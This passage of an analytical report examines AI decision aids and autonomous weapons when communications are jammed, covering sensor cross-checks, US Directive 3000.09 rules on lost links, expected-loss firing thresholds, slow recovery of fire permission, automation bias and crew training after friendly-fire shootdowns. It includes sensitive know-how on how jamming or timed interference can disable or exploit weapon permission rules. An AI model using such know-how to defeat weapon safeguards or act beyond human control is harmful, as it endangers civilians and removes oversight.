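Learned aids have one clear advantage over hand-written rules. Engineers can remove inputs at random during training, so the model learns how useful each combination of surviving sensors is. Someone writing rules would have to consider each combination separately. With six sources that either work or fail, there are 64 combinations. If each source can also be late or false, there are 4,096. Training on random gaps does not guarantee that the model will handle a new kind of gap, but it covers far more cases than an engineer could write out by hand.

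Testing can cover them as well if the sources are fixed, but they are not fixed when an AI agent chooses which ones to query. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can specify a system's inputs. They argue that agents weaken all eight, so an agent can pass every required test without giving testers good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. When one source stops sending data, an agent may turn to another. That could be very useful in a jammed environment, but the officer reading the result needs to know that the agent switched sources.

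### Could AI find the faulty sensor first?

AI could plausibly improve judgment under these conditions because software can compare sensors much faster than people can. Eight sources on one track form 28 pairs, so 50 tracks require 1,400 comparisons at every update, and a crew could make only a few of them.

Several of the accidents involved contradictions that a program could have caught. On Vincennes, crew members called out that the airliner was descending while the ship's system recorded a climb. Software that monitored the voice reports could have flagged the conflict within a second or two. In 2003, one Patriot battery spared an F/A-18 that had been labeled a missile because its officers had time to compare the label with the flight data. A computer could have made the same comparison almost at once. Even a jammed crew could use checks like these, because they rely on data already on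 board.

Other checks would also fail if the link did. A program could have detected that the unit that shot down PS752 had a misaligned radar, because the bearing of every departing airliner would have been wrong by the same angle. But the program would have needed the airport's flight data, which may never have reached the unit. If jamming leaves the aid with only one source, it has nothing to compare that source with, and the most useful thing it can do is report how much it has lost.

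False alarms set another limit. If each comparison wrongly reports a conflict once in 1,000 times, 1,400 comparisons produce an average of 1.4 false alarms per update. With an update every ten seconds, that is about 500 an hour, and the crew would soon ignore them. Cutting the error rate to one in 100,000 reduces this to about five an hour, but the stricter test will also miss small conflicts, such as a false position only a short distance from the true one. A conflict between two sources also doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, the crew or the software needs a third source that doesn't share a cause of failure with either.

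The argument is convincing within these limits, but it rests on arithmetic and old accidents and still needs a trial with real crews. Much of it doesn't require learned AI, since comparing two heights is just subtraction. Learned models are more useful for comparisons that no one can write as a formula, such as whether a satellite image shows the same kind of building as an intelligence record, which might have saved the school at Minab.

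Comparing an outdated record with a new image is also the kind of task in which *The Illusion of Grounding* found models giving up correct readings of an image because a document contradicted them. A model given both may repeat the record. The same paper tests a check that needs no extra training, which is to ask the model about the image alone and see whether its answer changes once it has the document. In a case like Minab, an analyst could treat such a change as a reason to look at the site again before approving it.

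## What may a system do when it cannot reach a person?

Software that detects a missing sensor still needs a rule for what to do next. It can refer the decision to an operator if the link works, but if jamming has cut that link too, it can only follow instructions it already has.

Suppose a commander wants to send helicopters through a valley at four o'clock. At two, the commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds a target, to destroy mobile missile launchers in the valley before three. At half past two, the link to the drone fails. Five minutes later, the drone's software labels a vehicle as a launcher, and no person has seen the vehicle.

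### Hold, continue or follow the purpose

The most cautious rule lets the drone attack only targets an operator has already selected. The Pentagon wrote this rule into its policy for some weapons in 2012. It fits the idea of meaningful human control, because nobody can scrutinise a target they have never seen. Jamming that cuts off the operator also tends to degrade the evidence about a target, so a drone that kept choosing targets would do so alone and with worse data than usual. If it wrongly holds fire, the commander can often send another aircraft or delay the helicopters, but nobody can reverse a strike on a water tanker and its driver. However, the rule also allows an enemy with a good jammer to disarm the drone. If the weapon is defending a ship against missiles, holding fire could kill the people it is protecting.

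Delegated authority is permission given in advance to act within stated limits without asking again. It would let the drone attack only launchers, only in the valley and only before three o'clock. Current Pentagon policy allows this if senior officials approve the weapon, and Patriot crews rely on something similar when they use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The best argument for it is that people judge better before a mission than during one. At two o'clock the commander has working links, a staff, a lawyer and time to think. But the limits cover only what the commander thought of. If the software classifies the water tanker as a launcher, none of the three limits would prevent the strike.

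Hepworth and colleagues favour command by intent, in which the machine would also receive the purpose of the mission. Junior officers are told the purpose in the same way under mission command, a practice that goes back to the 19th-century Prussian army. A drone given the helicopters' route and purpose could attack a launcher that threatened them from just outside the valley, or ignore a wrecked one inside it.

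CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for autonomous systems on practical grounds. Most drones are useless without a continuous link, and in Ukraine a strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people. CSIS wants systems that can plan a route, find a target and choose how to strike it when given only a goal. It finds that nobody has yet fielded this kind of full autonomy and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but it also writes that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

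Mission command has four functions in the research that Hepworth and colleagues review: setting the intent, assigning roles, setting constraints, and monitoring the situation. A dead link removes monitoring. A lieutenant who doesn't hear the helicopters expected at four o'clock can guess that the plan has changed, but a drone may be unable to. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Until machines can do so reliably, it seems safest to let a system treat a stated purpose as an extra reason to hold fire within its constraints, but not as permission to exceed them.

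### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, set a rule for lost communications. It applied to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was part of an unmanned platform, its designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" it would not select and engage anything an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could finish attacking a launcher its operator had chosen, but could not then choose another target. A 2017 amendment made only administrative changes.

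The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that sentence. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only in the glossary, among the possible causes of a "failure". Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but according to the glossary, this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets".

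The directive's definitions keep part of the old rule. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator counts as autonomous, whether or not its link works. Naming a type of target in advance, such as any tank of a certain model, doesn't change this. Under the directive, an operator selects a target only by choosing a particular one, such as a specific formation of enemy tanks. So the commander who sent the drone after any launcher in the valley had not selected a target as the directive defines it.

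Such a drone generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. The deletion changed less than it seems to, because the 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its rules. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. But the deletion did remove a plain sentence about lost links that engineers could design and test against.

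Neither the original DOD policy on autonomous weapons nor its 2023 revision requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the original before the revision.

The directive does have a rule for stopping. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intended, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time and used "seek" instead of "obtain". A drone can seek input over a dead link but can't obtain it, so under the newer wording it must stop. However, losing the link does not trigger this rule by itself. At 2:35 the drone in the valley is still inside its limits and may continue if senior officials have approved it for such use, but it must stop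 at three o'clock.

Some defensive weapons need no senior review. In 2012 this exemption covered operator-supervised weapons that defended a manned base, or that defended a manned vehicle or ship from on board. The 2023 version also covers weapons that defend a base or ship remotely over a network, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. These added uses are more likely to depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

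A weapon counts as "operator-supervised" only if its design lets the operator step in and end an engagement, even during a system failure. The directive's glossary lists jamming as a cause of failure, so at least on a strict reading, a weapon that nobody can stop once an enemy jams it should not qualify. The directive doesn't state this explicitly, and a revision could usefully do so.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the memorandum also reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

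The update may also change what counts as a weapon. The directive covers only weapon systems, and people usually apply its definition to the drone or missile that does the damage. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without further intervention. Otherwise, an army could comply with the rules for each drone while software elsewhere chose all their targets.

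### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard found in 2023 that ten countries investing heavily in military AI, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023), which worked with the clinic, called the new American directive on these weapons an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks.

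In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia did not join them. Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The UN expert group's meetings in late 2026 may have changed these positions.

None of these phrases specifies what the drone should do at 2:35. The expert group's compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", can attract both sides partly because it leaves this open. One government could read it as requiring the drone to hold fire, while another could count the commander's decision at two o'clock as human judgement and control. A treaty rule about lost links would be more specific and easier to test, since inspectors could cut the link and watch what the weapon did, though an army could change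 the software after they left.

### How sure must the system be?

If a commander does let a system fire without asking, it needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, Lf the loss from hitting a friend or civilian, and Lm the loss from missing a real threat. Firing causes a loss only if the target is not hostile, so its expected loss is (1 − p)Lf. Holding fire causes a loss only if the target is hostile, so its expected loss is pLm. Firing is the better choice when

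(1 − p)Lf < pLm

which rearranges to

p > Lf / (Lf + Lm)

This is the earlier rule for when a crew should refuse a recommendation, applied to the system's own decision to fire. If hitting a friend is ten times as bad as missing a threat, the system should fire only when its confidence that the target is a threat exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. At a confidence of 0.97, firing has an expected loss of 0.3 (in units of one missed threat) and holding has an expected loss of 0.97, so the system should fire. If it loses a sensor and its confidence falls to 0.85, the expected loss is 1.5 for firing and 0.85 for holding, so it should hold.

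| Loss from hitting a friend, compared with missing a threat | Threshold | At 0.97 | At 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 0.10 | Fire | Fire |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | Fire | Fire |
| Ten times as bad | 0.91 | Fire | Hold |
| Fifty times as bad | 0.98 | Hold | Hold |

The first row might describe a missile approaching a crowded ship, and the last might describe a drone searching for vehicles near a town. The same sensor damage changes the decision only in the third row, so no single confidence level can suit every weapon.

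The calculation also shows the value of the lost link. If an operator could answer immediately and was always right, asking would reduce the expected loss by 0.3 at a confidence of 0.97. At a confidence of 0.85, it would reduce the loss by 0.85, nearly three times as much. Jamming a sensor lowers the system's confidence, so an enemy who also jams the operator's link cuts off the answer when it is more valuable.

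All of this assumes that the software stays calibrated after it loses a sensor. It may not, so a threshold also needs a separate check on system health.

Choosing Lf and Lm means deciding how much harm to friends and civilians a mission justifies, so neither a programmer nor a model trained on past engagements should set them. In the Department of Defense, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. That work could provide a department-wide minimum, but Lm depends on the mission, since missing a launcher matters less if the helicopters can take another route.

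The commander who authorises the mission should therefore set both losses before launch, with legal advice. They should include a separate setting for when the link is down, because the drone then can't find out whether another aircraft has the target covered. Commanders should be allowed to be stricter than the department's minimum, but not more lenient. Setting the losses early stops a frightened crew from lowering the threshold under attack, but it also stops them from correcting a bad figure. An attack that the law of war forbids is unlawful whatever losses the commander chooses.

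### What silence means

A system or crew that gets no answer to a question has to interpret the silence somehow. If it needs approval, it may not act without a reply. The standing order for the Tor-M1 that shot down PS752 set this rule, but the operator fired anyway. Under command by negation, which Gettysburg's group used, it may proceed unless it is told not to. Rules can set either convention, but silence is evidence about the target only if the question arrived and someone was there to answer it.

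Suppose the crew is 85% sure that a track is hostile, so there is a 15% chance that it is friendly. Headquarters would object to firing on a friend 90% of the time and would never object to firing on an enemy. The crew announces that it intends to fire and hears no objection. If the link works, the chance that the track is friendly falls to

(0.15 × 0.10) / (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85) = 1.7%

With a threshold of 0.91, the crew should fire only if that chance is below about 9%, so the silence changes the decision from holding to firing. But if the link is dead, headquarters could not have objected whatever the track was, so the chance stays at 15% and the crew should hold.

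Often the crew won't know which is true. If there is a 50% chance that the link is dead, the chance that the target is a friend, given the silence, is 8.8%, just low enough to fire. If there is a 60% chance that the link is dead, it is 10.1%, and the crew should hold fire. The decision to fire can therefore depend on how confident the crew is that the link works, which it may never have considered.

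A commander can reasonably treat silence as consent if the crew has recent proof that the link works and that someone at the other end is following the same track. Without that proof, the commander should either require an explicit answer or admit that the crew has delegated authority and is deciding alone. If a procedure counts a failed radio link as approval, headquarters will appear to have shared in a decision it didn't know about.

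### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

When permission to fire depends on a threshold, the drone may gain and lose that permission several times a minute if its confidence hovers around 0.91. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails. It should regain the permission only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed the evidence, or an operator has approved again. Engineers already use this principle, called hysteresis, to stop equipment from switching rapidly on and off around a limit.

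In an invented example, a drone loses permission whenever its confidence drops below 0.91. Under slow recovery, it regains permission only after its confidence has stayed at 0.95 or above for 30 seconds.

| Time | Confidence | May it fire with one threshold? | May it fire with slow recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 s | 0.85 | No | No |
| 20 s | 0.93 | Yes | No |
| 30 s | 0.88 | No | No |
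| 40 s | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| 50 to 70 s | 0.96 to 0.97 | Yes | No |
| 80 s | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

With one threshold, an enemy who briefly stopped jamming at 20 seconds could cause the drone to fire after a single good reading. Slow recovery prevents that. A longer wait protects less well against spoofing, because someone who can send one false position report can probably keep sending them for 30 seconds. Confirmation from a source the enemy does not control protects against spoofing much better than waiting does.

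Oktenli proposes that designers state what must be true before the weapon may take each action. Navigating might need only a reliable position, while firing might also need a fresh identification and a check that no protected site is nearby. Lawyers could examine these conditions before anyone uses the weapon. Each permission would also be tied to the evidence that justified it, and would lapse if the track, the software version or the navigation data changed. If a permission were tied only to a track number, it could pass to a different aircraft when that number was reassigned, as the airliner's first number was on Vincennes.

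Under Oktenli's proposal, testers would attack the recovery rule as well as the software that identifies targets. According to Oktenli, Pentagon procedures already call for tests under electronic attack and with degraded systems, but do not make it standard to record how the weapon's permissions change. He reports no trials of his own, so the proposal is still a design argument.

The same principle of slow recovery could help human crews. Gettysburg's IFF seemed to recover after every reset. A crew following this principle would have kept treating it as unreliable until it had correctly identified known friendly aircraft for a set time.

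One objection is that an enemy who knows that jamming reduces the weapon's permissions can stay safe by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving the weapon with full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might keep following the launcher, move to a better position, relay data or fly home. It might also remain free to attack some kinds of target that several independent onboard sensors can identify.

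This reply answers part of the objection. A drone that follows a launcher until the link returns is still useful, and a jammer that transmits continuously reveals its position. But if the drone needs outside confirmation before it may attack, the launcher is safe from it for as long as the jamming lasts, which may be long enough to shoot at the helicopters. The commander has then accepted a missed threat to avoid a wrongful strike, and the loss threshold shows whether that was the right choice. For a ship under missile attack, Lm, the loss from a missed threat, may be so high that the weapon should keep its permission to fire even when the evidence is poor.

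Slow recovery also lets an enemy keep a weapon from firing without jamming it continuously. Oktenli warns about pulses of interference that cause a weapon to regain permission too early, but pulses could also keep it from regaining permission at all. If recovery takes 30 seconds of clean data, a one-second burst every 30 seconds would restart the clock each time. The jammer would be silent for 29 seconds out of 30, and the weapon would never fire. With a single threshold, the same bursts would stop it for only about one second in 30. Designers could reduce this problem by not restarting the clock from zero after a very short interruption, but a spoofer could exploit any allowance for gaps. Oktenli is therefore right to let the recovery rule vary from weapon to weapon.

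### Can a decision made hours ago still count?

The commander's judgment at two o'clock relied on facts that could change. Suppose the commander is 97% sure at launch that anything the software labels a launcher in that valley really is an enemy launcher. Each hour brings a 3% chance that this stops being true, for example because a friendly unit with similar vehicles moves in. If we assume, for simplicity, that every identification after such a change is wrong, the confidence after t hours is

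0.97 × 0.97ᵗ

With a threshold of 0.91, the permission should expire after a little over two hours, so the commander's one-hour limit is well within the allowed time. With a threshold of 0.10, as for the crowded ship, the permission would last about three days by the same calculation. How long an old judgment remains usable therefore depends on the losses as well as on how quickly the situation changes.

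Particular events matter more than the average rate. Suppose that at 2:45 the helicopter flight is cancelled and a friendly patrol heads for the valley. If the commander expected patrols and excluded the road they use, the earlier decision still covers the situation. If nobody considered a patrol, the drone might attack it while obeying every limit. The log would contain a valid authorisation even though nobody had judged the risk to a patrol.

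Changes of plan exposed Gettysburg to the same danger, because its crew could not know from decisions made before takeoff which of the reassigned jets were still in the air.

After the link fails, headquarters can't recall the drone, but it knows where the drone may fire and when that permission ends, so it can keep the patrol out of the valley until three o'clock. This is a practical advantage of fixed limits over command by intent. If the drone could leave the valley whenever leaving seemed to serve the mission, nobody could tell the patrol where it would be safe to wait.

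## Which designs and training keep judgment real?

When nobody can reach a weapon, permission rules govern it. A crew that still has a working console and a little time can do more than follow rules if its displays, procedures and training help it notice a wrong recommendation. Researchers have tested few of the possible remedies on missile crews, and most of the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and volunteers, or from accidents that a remedy might have prevented.

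### Showing what has failed

A display could show, beside each track, which sources support it, how old their data is and whether the sources are working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on watch on Gettysburg did not know about the IFF fault. If the display had noted beside each "unknown" jet that the IFF had needed five resets in five hours, they would have known without being told by the previous watch.

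The case for this remedy rests mainly on accidents like that one. A health display can also report only the faults that the equipment detects. The Tornado's transponder probably lost power without any sign in the cockpit, and the radar that misdirected the unit in Tehran was working normally apart from its alignment. Crews can partly address this by repeatedly interrogating an aircraft whose identity they already know, such as the ship's own helicopter. A missing reply would show that something in the chain has failed, but a reply wouldn't confirm that the next jet's transponder works.

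Warnings also stop helping when there are too many. Hawley observes that automation leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more system status indicators to monitor. A short note on the track itself, shown only when a fault changes what the track means, would add less to that load than a separate panel of lights.

### Showing the aid's confidence

The best experiment on confidence displays is McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated reading of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were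 also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

This is good evidence because the participants were professionals, the aid was a learned system, and McGuirl and Sarter measured stalls as well as opinions. But a pilot who responds wrongly to ice can often see that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else. A missile crew rarely gets a second attempt, so it would benefit less.

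Two later studies reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had less encouraging results. In one, confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice, but their decisions did not improve. The people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that it was unsure didn't help them find the answer. A crew with a jammed link could easily have the same problem. In the other study, explanations made people accept more correct advice without making them reject more wrong advice.

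People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated aid. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's stated confidence, guessed whether its answer was right and immediately found out. They improved steadily, even when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. A missile crew rarely gets such prompt feedback, and a correction learned with every sensor working could mislead the crew after a sensor fails. Trainers could provide the feedback in a simulator, with separate sessions for each kind of failure. In the field, the software should stop showing its confidence figure if engineers have never tested that figure with the current combination of failures.

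Sarter concluded that an imperfect aid may be safer if it only describes the situation, because wrong commands had done more harm than wrong descriptions in an earlier icing experiment. Wrong information also did more harm when the icing was unfamiliar to the pilots. Applying Sarter's conclusion to air defence would mean showing the crew "fast, descending, no IFF reply" before "anti-radiation missile". The crew would then have to do more of the interpretation itself, which takes time and skill.

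### Asking the operator first

Another approach is to hide the recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgment. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews the evidence and finds that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard.

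People who have formed a firm view are harder to sway. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident people switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Their resistance helps only if confident people are usually right. The analysis was exploratory and covered just 27 people.

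Even experts who commit to a judgment first give up much of their independence when they see an AI's. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made an estimate, saw the AI's and then revised their own. On average, their revised estimates fell about halfway between the two, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the AI's influence. A decision to fire is all or nothing, so the same influence could leave some crews' decisions unchanged and push other crews to the wrong one.

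The operator also needs to be able to answer "can't tell". In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%, although it made them more willing to override the AI.

On a Patriot console, the software could hide its label for five seconds while the operator chose "friendly", "hostile" or "can't tell". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have seen an object descending towards them that didn't answer IFF, and "can't tell" was probably the best answer available. That answer would have saved the jet only if it had counted under the rules as a reason to ask or wait. An operator who judges before seeing the label can't be influenced by it, but still depends on the same radar as the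 software.

### More than one switch

Patriot's automatic mode gives its operators few points at which to influence an engagement. With more such points, a crew could, for example, automate its fire against ballistic missiles while still identifying everything else itself.

Aegis already gives its crew more choice than Patriot does over what to automate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two systems' functions. An Aegis crew can separately automate IFF queries, the assignment of identities and the removal of false tracks. Other settings determine whether the system only alerts the crew to a threat or also fires at it. Patriot has one setting for identification and one for engagement.

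No experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements. Extra control points can also add confusion, as the standby procedure did in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. Aegis's three identification functions alone can be on or off in eight combinations. A crew needs to see which combination is active and what its next order will do. For instance, it needs a warning if "ready" will cause an immediate launch.

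The Cove suggests stricter firing orders for units isolated by poor communications, a lesson it draws from the Tornado shootdown for Australia's new air-defence missiles. The battery that shot down the Tornado was under "weapons tight", which allows fire at anything identified as hostile, although its crew could not see the whole air picture. Stricter orders alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew fired in self-defence, which even the strictest standard order, "weapons hold", permits. The commander would also have had to narrow what counted as an attack on the battery, for example by excluding missile types that Iraq didn't have.

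### A source on a different link

A second source of information helps most when the first has failed, so it must not fail for the same reason. Suppose a data link and a voice radio are each down 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together 1% of the time. If a single relay causes most of the failures of both, that figure could be about 8%, and the voice radio adds very little. The battery that shot down the Tornado had this weakness because all its communications from headquarters came through one neighbouring unit.

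Some independent sources can be used without a data link at the moment of decision. A crew can load the day's flight plan and safe corridors before the mission, or keep a list of aircraft still to land and cross each one off. Both become outdated if commanders change the plan, as they did on the night Gettysburg fired. A flight plan that arrived over the data link may also contain the same mistake as the link's picture.

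The crew may also be able to use evidence that the aid has ignored. The Tornado was flying as one of a pair, and according to The Cove, the second jet's IFF was working. A crew expecting two aircraft might have wondered why an enemy missile was following the same route as a friendly jet. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, recommended getting independent evidence by directing as many aircraft as possible to any contact that did not answer IFF. A pilot who can see the object doesn't depend on the ship's IFF, but needs time to get there and a working radio to report back.

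### Someone whose job is to object

The Navy's investigators blamed the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a lack of "forceful backup", but requiring a second person to challenge doubtful decisions is not enough. In Skitka's study, pairs followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone, and on Vincennes an officer warned the captain, who fired anyway.

A more demanding version would give one sailor the task of arguing that the target is friendly. That sailor would watch the list of returning aircraft instead of the threat display and could delay a launch for a few seconds by objecting. The captain could overrule the objection but would have to do so explicitly. A junior sailor would find it easier to speak up because objecting would be part of the job. The arrangement would fail if the sailor objected to everything, or if the sailor and the captain relied on the same faulty display.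 No trial with a missile crew appears to have tested it.

Everyone must also recognise the objection immediately. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but that commanders saw the danger too late for the word to help. Calls to cease fire also went unheeded that night, so crews should practise calling "Bittersweet" in a noisy room with several voice circuits active, until it stops a launch without discussion.

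### Expertise, and practice with broken equipment

All of these remedies depend on skill. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, argue that automation often makes an operator's job harder to learn, because a crew has to know what the computer does and recognise when it is doing it badly. They distinguish routine expertise, which is enough while the equipment works, from the adaptive expertise needed when it doesn't. Crews have to master routine expertise before they can acquire the adaptive kind.

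The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed surprises", confusing events that the crew has not been told to expect. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warn against just replaying the accidents of 2003, because the next failure will probably look different. One exercise might leave old IFF replies on the screen, and another might rotate the radar picture or delay every message by 20 seconds. Manzey's experiments support such practice, since people who saw the aid fail in training were more careful later. Too many failures could leave a crew unwilling to trust anything, so Hawley and Mares want operators to avoid both blind faith and wholesale mistrust.

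In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley writes that the Army also added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. The center would give more people a wider view and could take over the decision to fire. In the 2006 field test, crews again fired on simulated friendly aircraft.

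The result doesn't show that the Fire Coordination Center was a bad idea, because either the new arrangement or poor training could have caused the errors. Hawley's team had warned during the preparations that the crews were completing their training events without reaching the required standard. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software nevertheless did not address most of these problems.

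By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Similar mistakes continued in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had mostly added new exercises to its old curriculum, so these results are better evidence of the limits of small changes than of how well the deeper training Hawley proposed would work.

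### Was the Navy doing better?

Kahn and colleagues argued in November 2024 that the Army and Navy used similar automation in different ways. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy's Aegis training and doctrine favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy fared better in the comparison, though Kahn and colleagues cited Vincennes as proof that its approach could also fail.

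A month later, Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets. The ship had the larger team, and nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis fired on its own. This is strong evidence that adding people and giving them the decision is not enough when the team lacks the information it needs.

The shootdown does not show that the Army's approach was better. Air Force Times reported that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. If each attempt had led to one engagement, Gettysburg's two shots would be about 1% of engagements, compared with Patriot's 18% in 2003. This comparison is rough because the Navy has not published a count of engagements and the two campaigns had very different air traffic. Kahn and colleagues compared rules and training documents, and did not measure how many wrong identifications either service's crews caught.

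The 1991 manual, one of those documents, also weakens their argument. It warned sailors that their IFF might be faulty, but told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed the manual could doubt its IFF and still shoot down a friendly jet. It is unclear whether the rule was still in force in 2024.

After Vincennes, the Navy also spent more than a decade researching what its crews needed. The research, which Hawley and Mares summarise, concluded that good decisions depend on deep technical and tactical knowledge, that Aegis crews should practise adapting to ambiguous situations, and that ships should train whole teams as well as individuals. Although the Navy had known this for years, Gettysburg went to war after losing most of its planned exercise with the carrier group. The lesson for the Army, whose Fire Coordination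 Center resembled the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, is that copying the room does not provide the training.

### What the Navy repaired

According to TWZ, the Navy told reporters in December 2025 that it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing deficiencies in Aegis. Officials said contractors were working to fix the IFF software across the fleet. The fighting, which involved more than 30 surface warships, had exposed several faults in the Aegis code. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives through the organisation that develops its surface-warfare tactics.

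The software repair is probably the most valuable step, because it helps every crew without their having to do anything. It won't protect them from the next fault, and it is unclear from the public account whether displays now warn a new watch about unreliable IFF. The Navy also has not described the 15 initiatives in enough detail to show whether crews practise with failed equipment. The figures measure effort, so the Navy would have to test sailors to find out whether they now catch more wrong identifications.

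### An exercise that counts caught errors

Such a test could run in a simulator, with several crews facing similar scenarios under three conditions. In the first, all links work. In the second, the instructors cut the data link and IFF without telling the crew. In the third, they cut both, but a warning appears at once. In every condition, 50 out of 1,000 tracks are friendly aircraft that the system labels hostile. The instructors record each label the crew rejects, whether the crew asks for help, and how long the crew takes to notice the loss.

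These invented results illustrate what the Navy could learn. The last column gives d′, which measures how well a crew tells wrong labels from right ones.

| Condition | Wrong labels rejected, of 50 | Right labels rejected, of 950 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links working | 40 | 38 | 2.6 |
| Links cut, no warning | 10 | 38 | 0.9 |
| Links cut, with warning | 25 | 133 | 1.1 |

The warning saves 15 more friendly aircraft, but the crews also reject 95 more real threats. It makes them more cautious without making them much better at telling friend from enemy. A navy with these results should keep the warning and fund an independent source next. If the third row had looked like the first, the warning alone would have been enough. A fourth condition could test the independent source the same way.

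At two tracks a minute, the three conditions would take 25 hours, or two and a half hours for each of ten crews. A much smaller test would contain too few wrong labels to compare the conditions. The crews also need proper training beforehand. Otherwise, as in the Army's 2006 test, poor results could come from lack of preparation instead of the design.

American rules already require part of this. Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against an enemy who takes countermeasures. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows them the system's status. Oktenli noted that Pentagon procedures call for tests under electronic attack and with degraded systems. But the directive sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch, and it does not cover software that only recommends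 targets.

Testing has also tended to neglect the operator. Hawley reported in 2007 that the Army treated soldiers' performance as support for the system rather than as part of the system's performance, and that testers relied heavily on questionnaires. Crews who don't know what a new system can do can't easily report what they missed. Richard and colleagues quote the Pentagon's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for its Agent Network. That promise would be easier to judge if the Pentagon published how often operators catch the system's errors when communications links are cut.

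### Can a crew afford the time?

Several of the remedies take almost no time during an engagement. This matters because the strongest objection to extra checks is that crews don't have time for them, especially in a large missile attack. Repairs, training and loading flight plans all happen beforehand, and a note about system health is already on the screen when the track appears. Crew members can also work in parallel, with one checking the list of returning aircraft while another prepares a launcher that can't yet fire.

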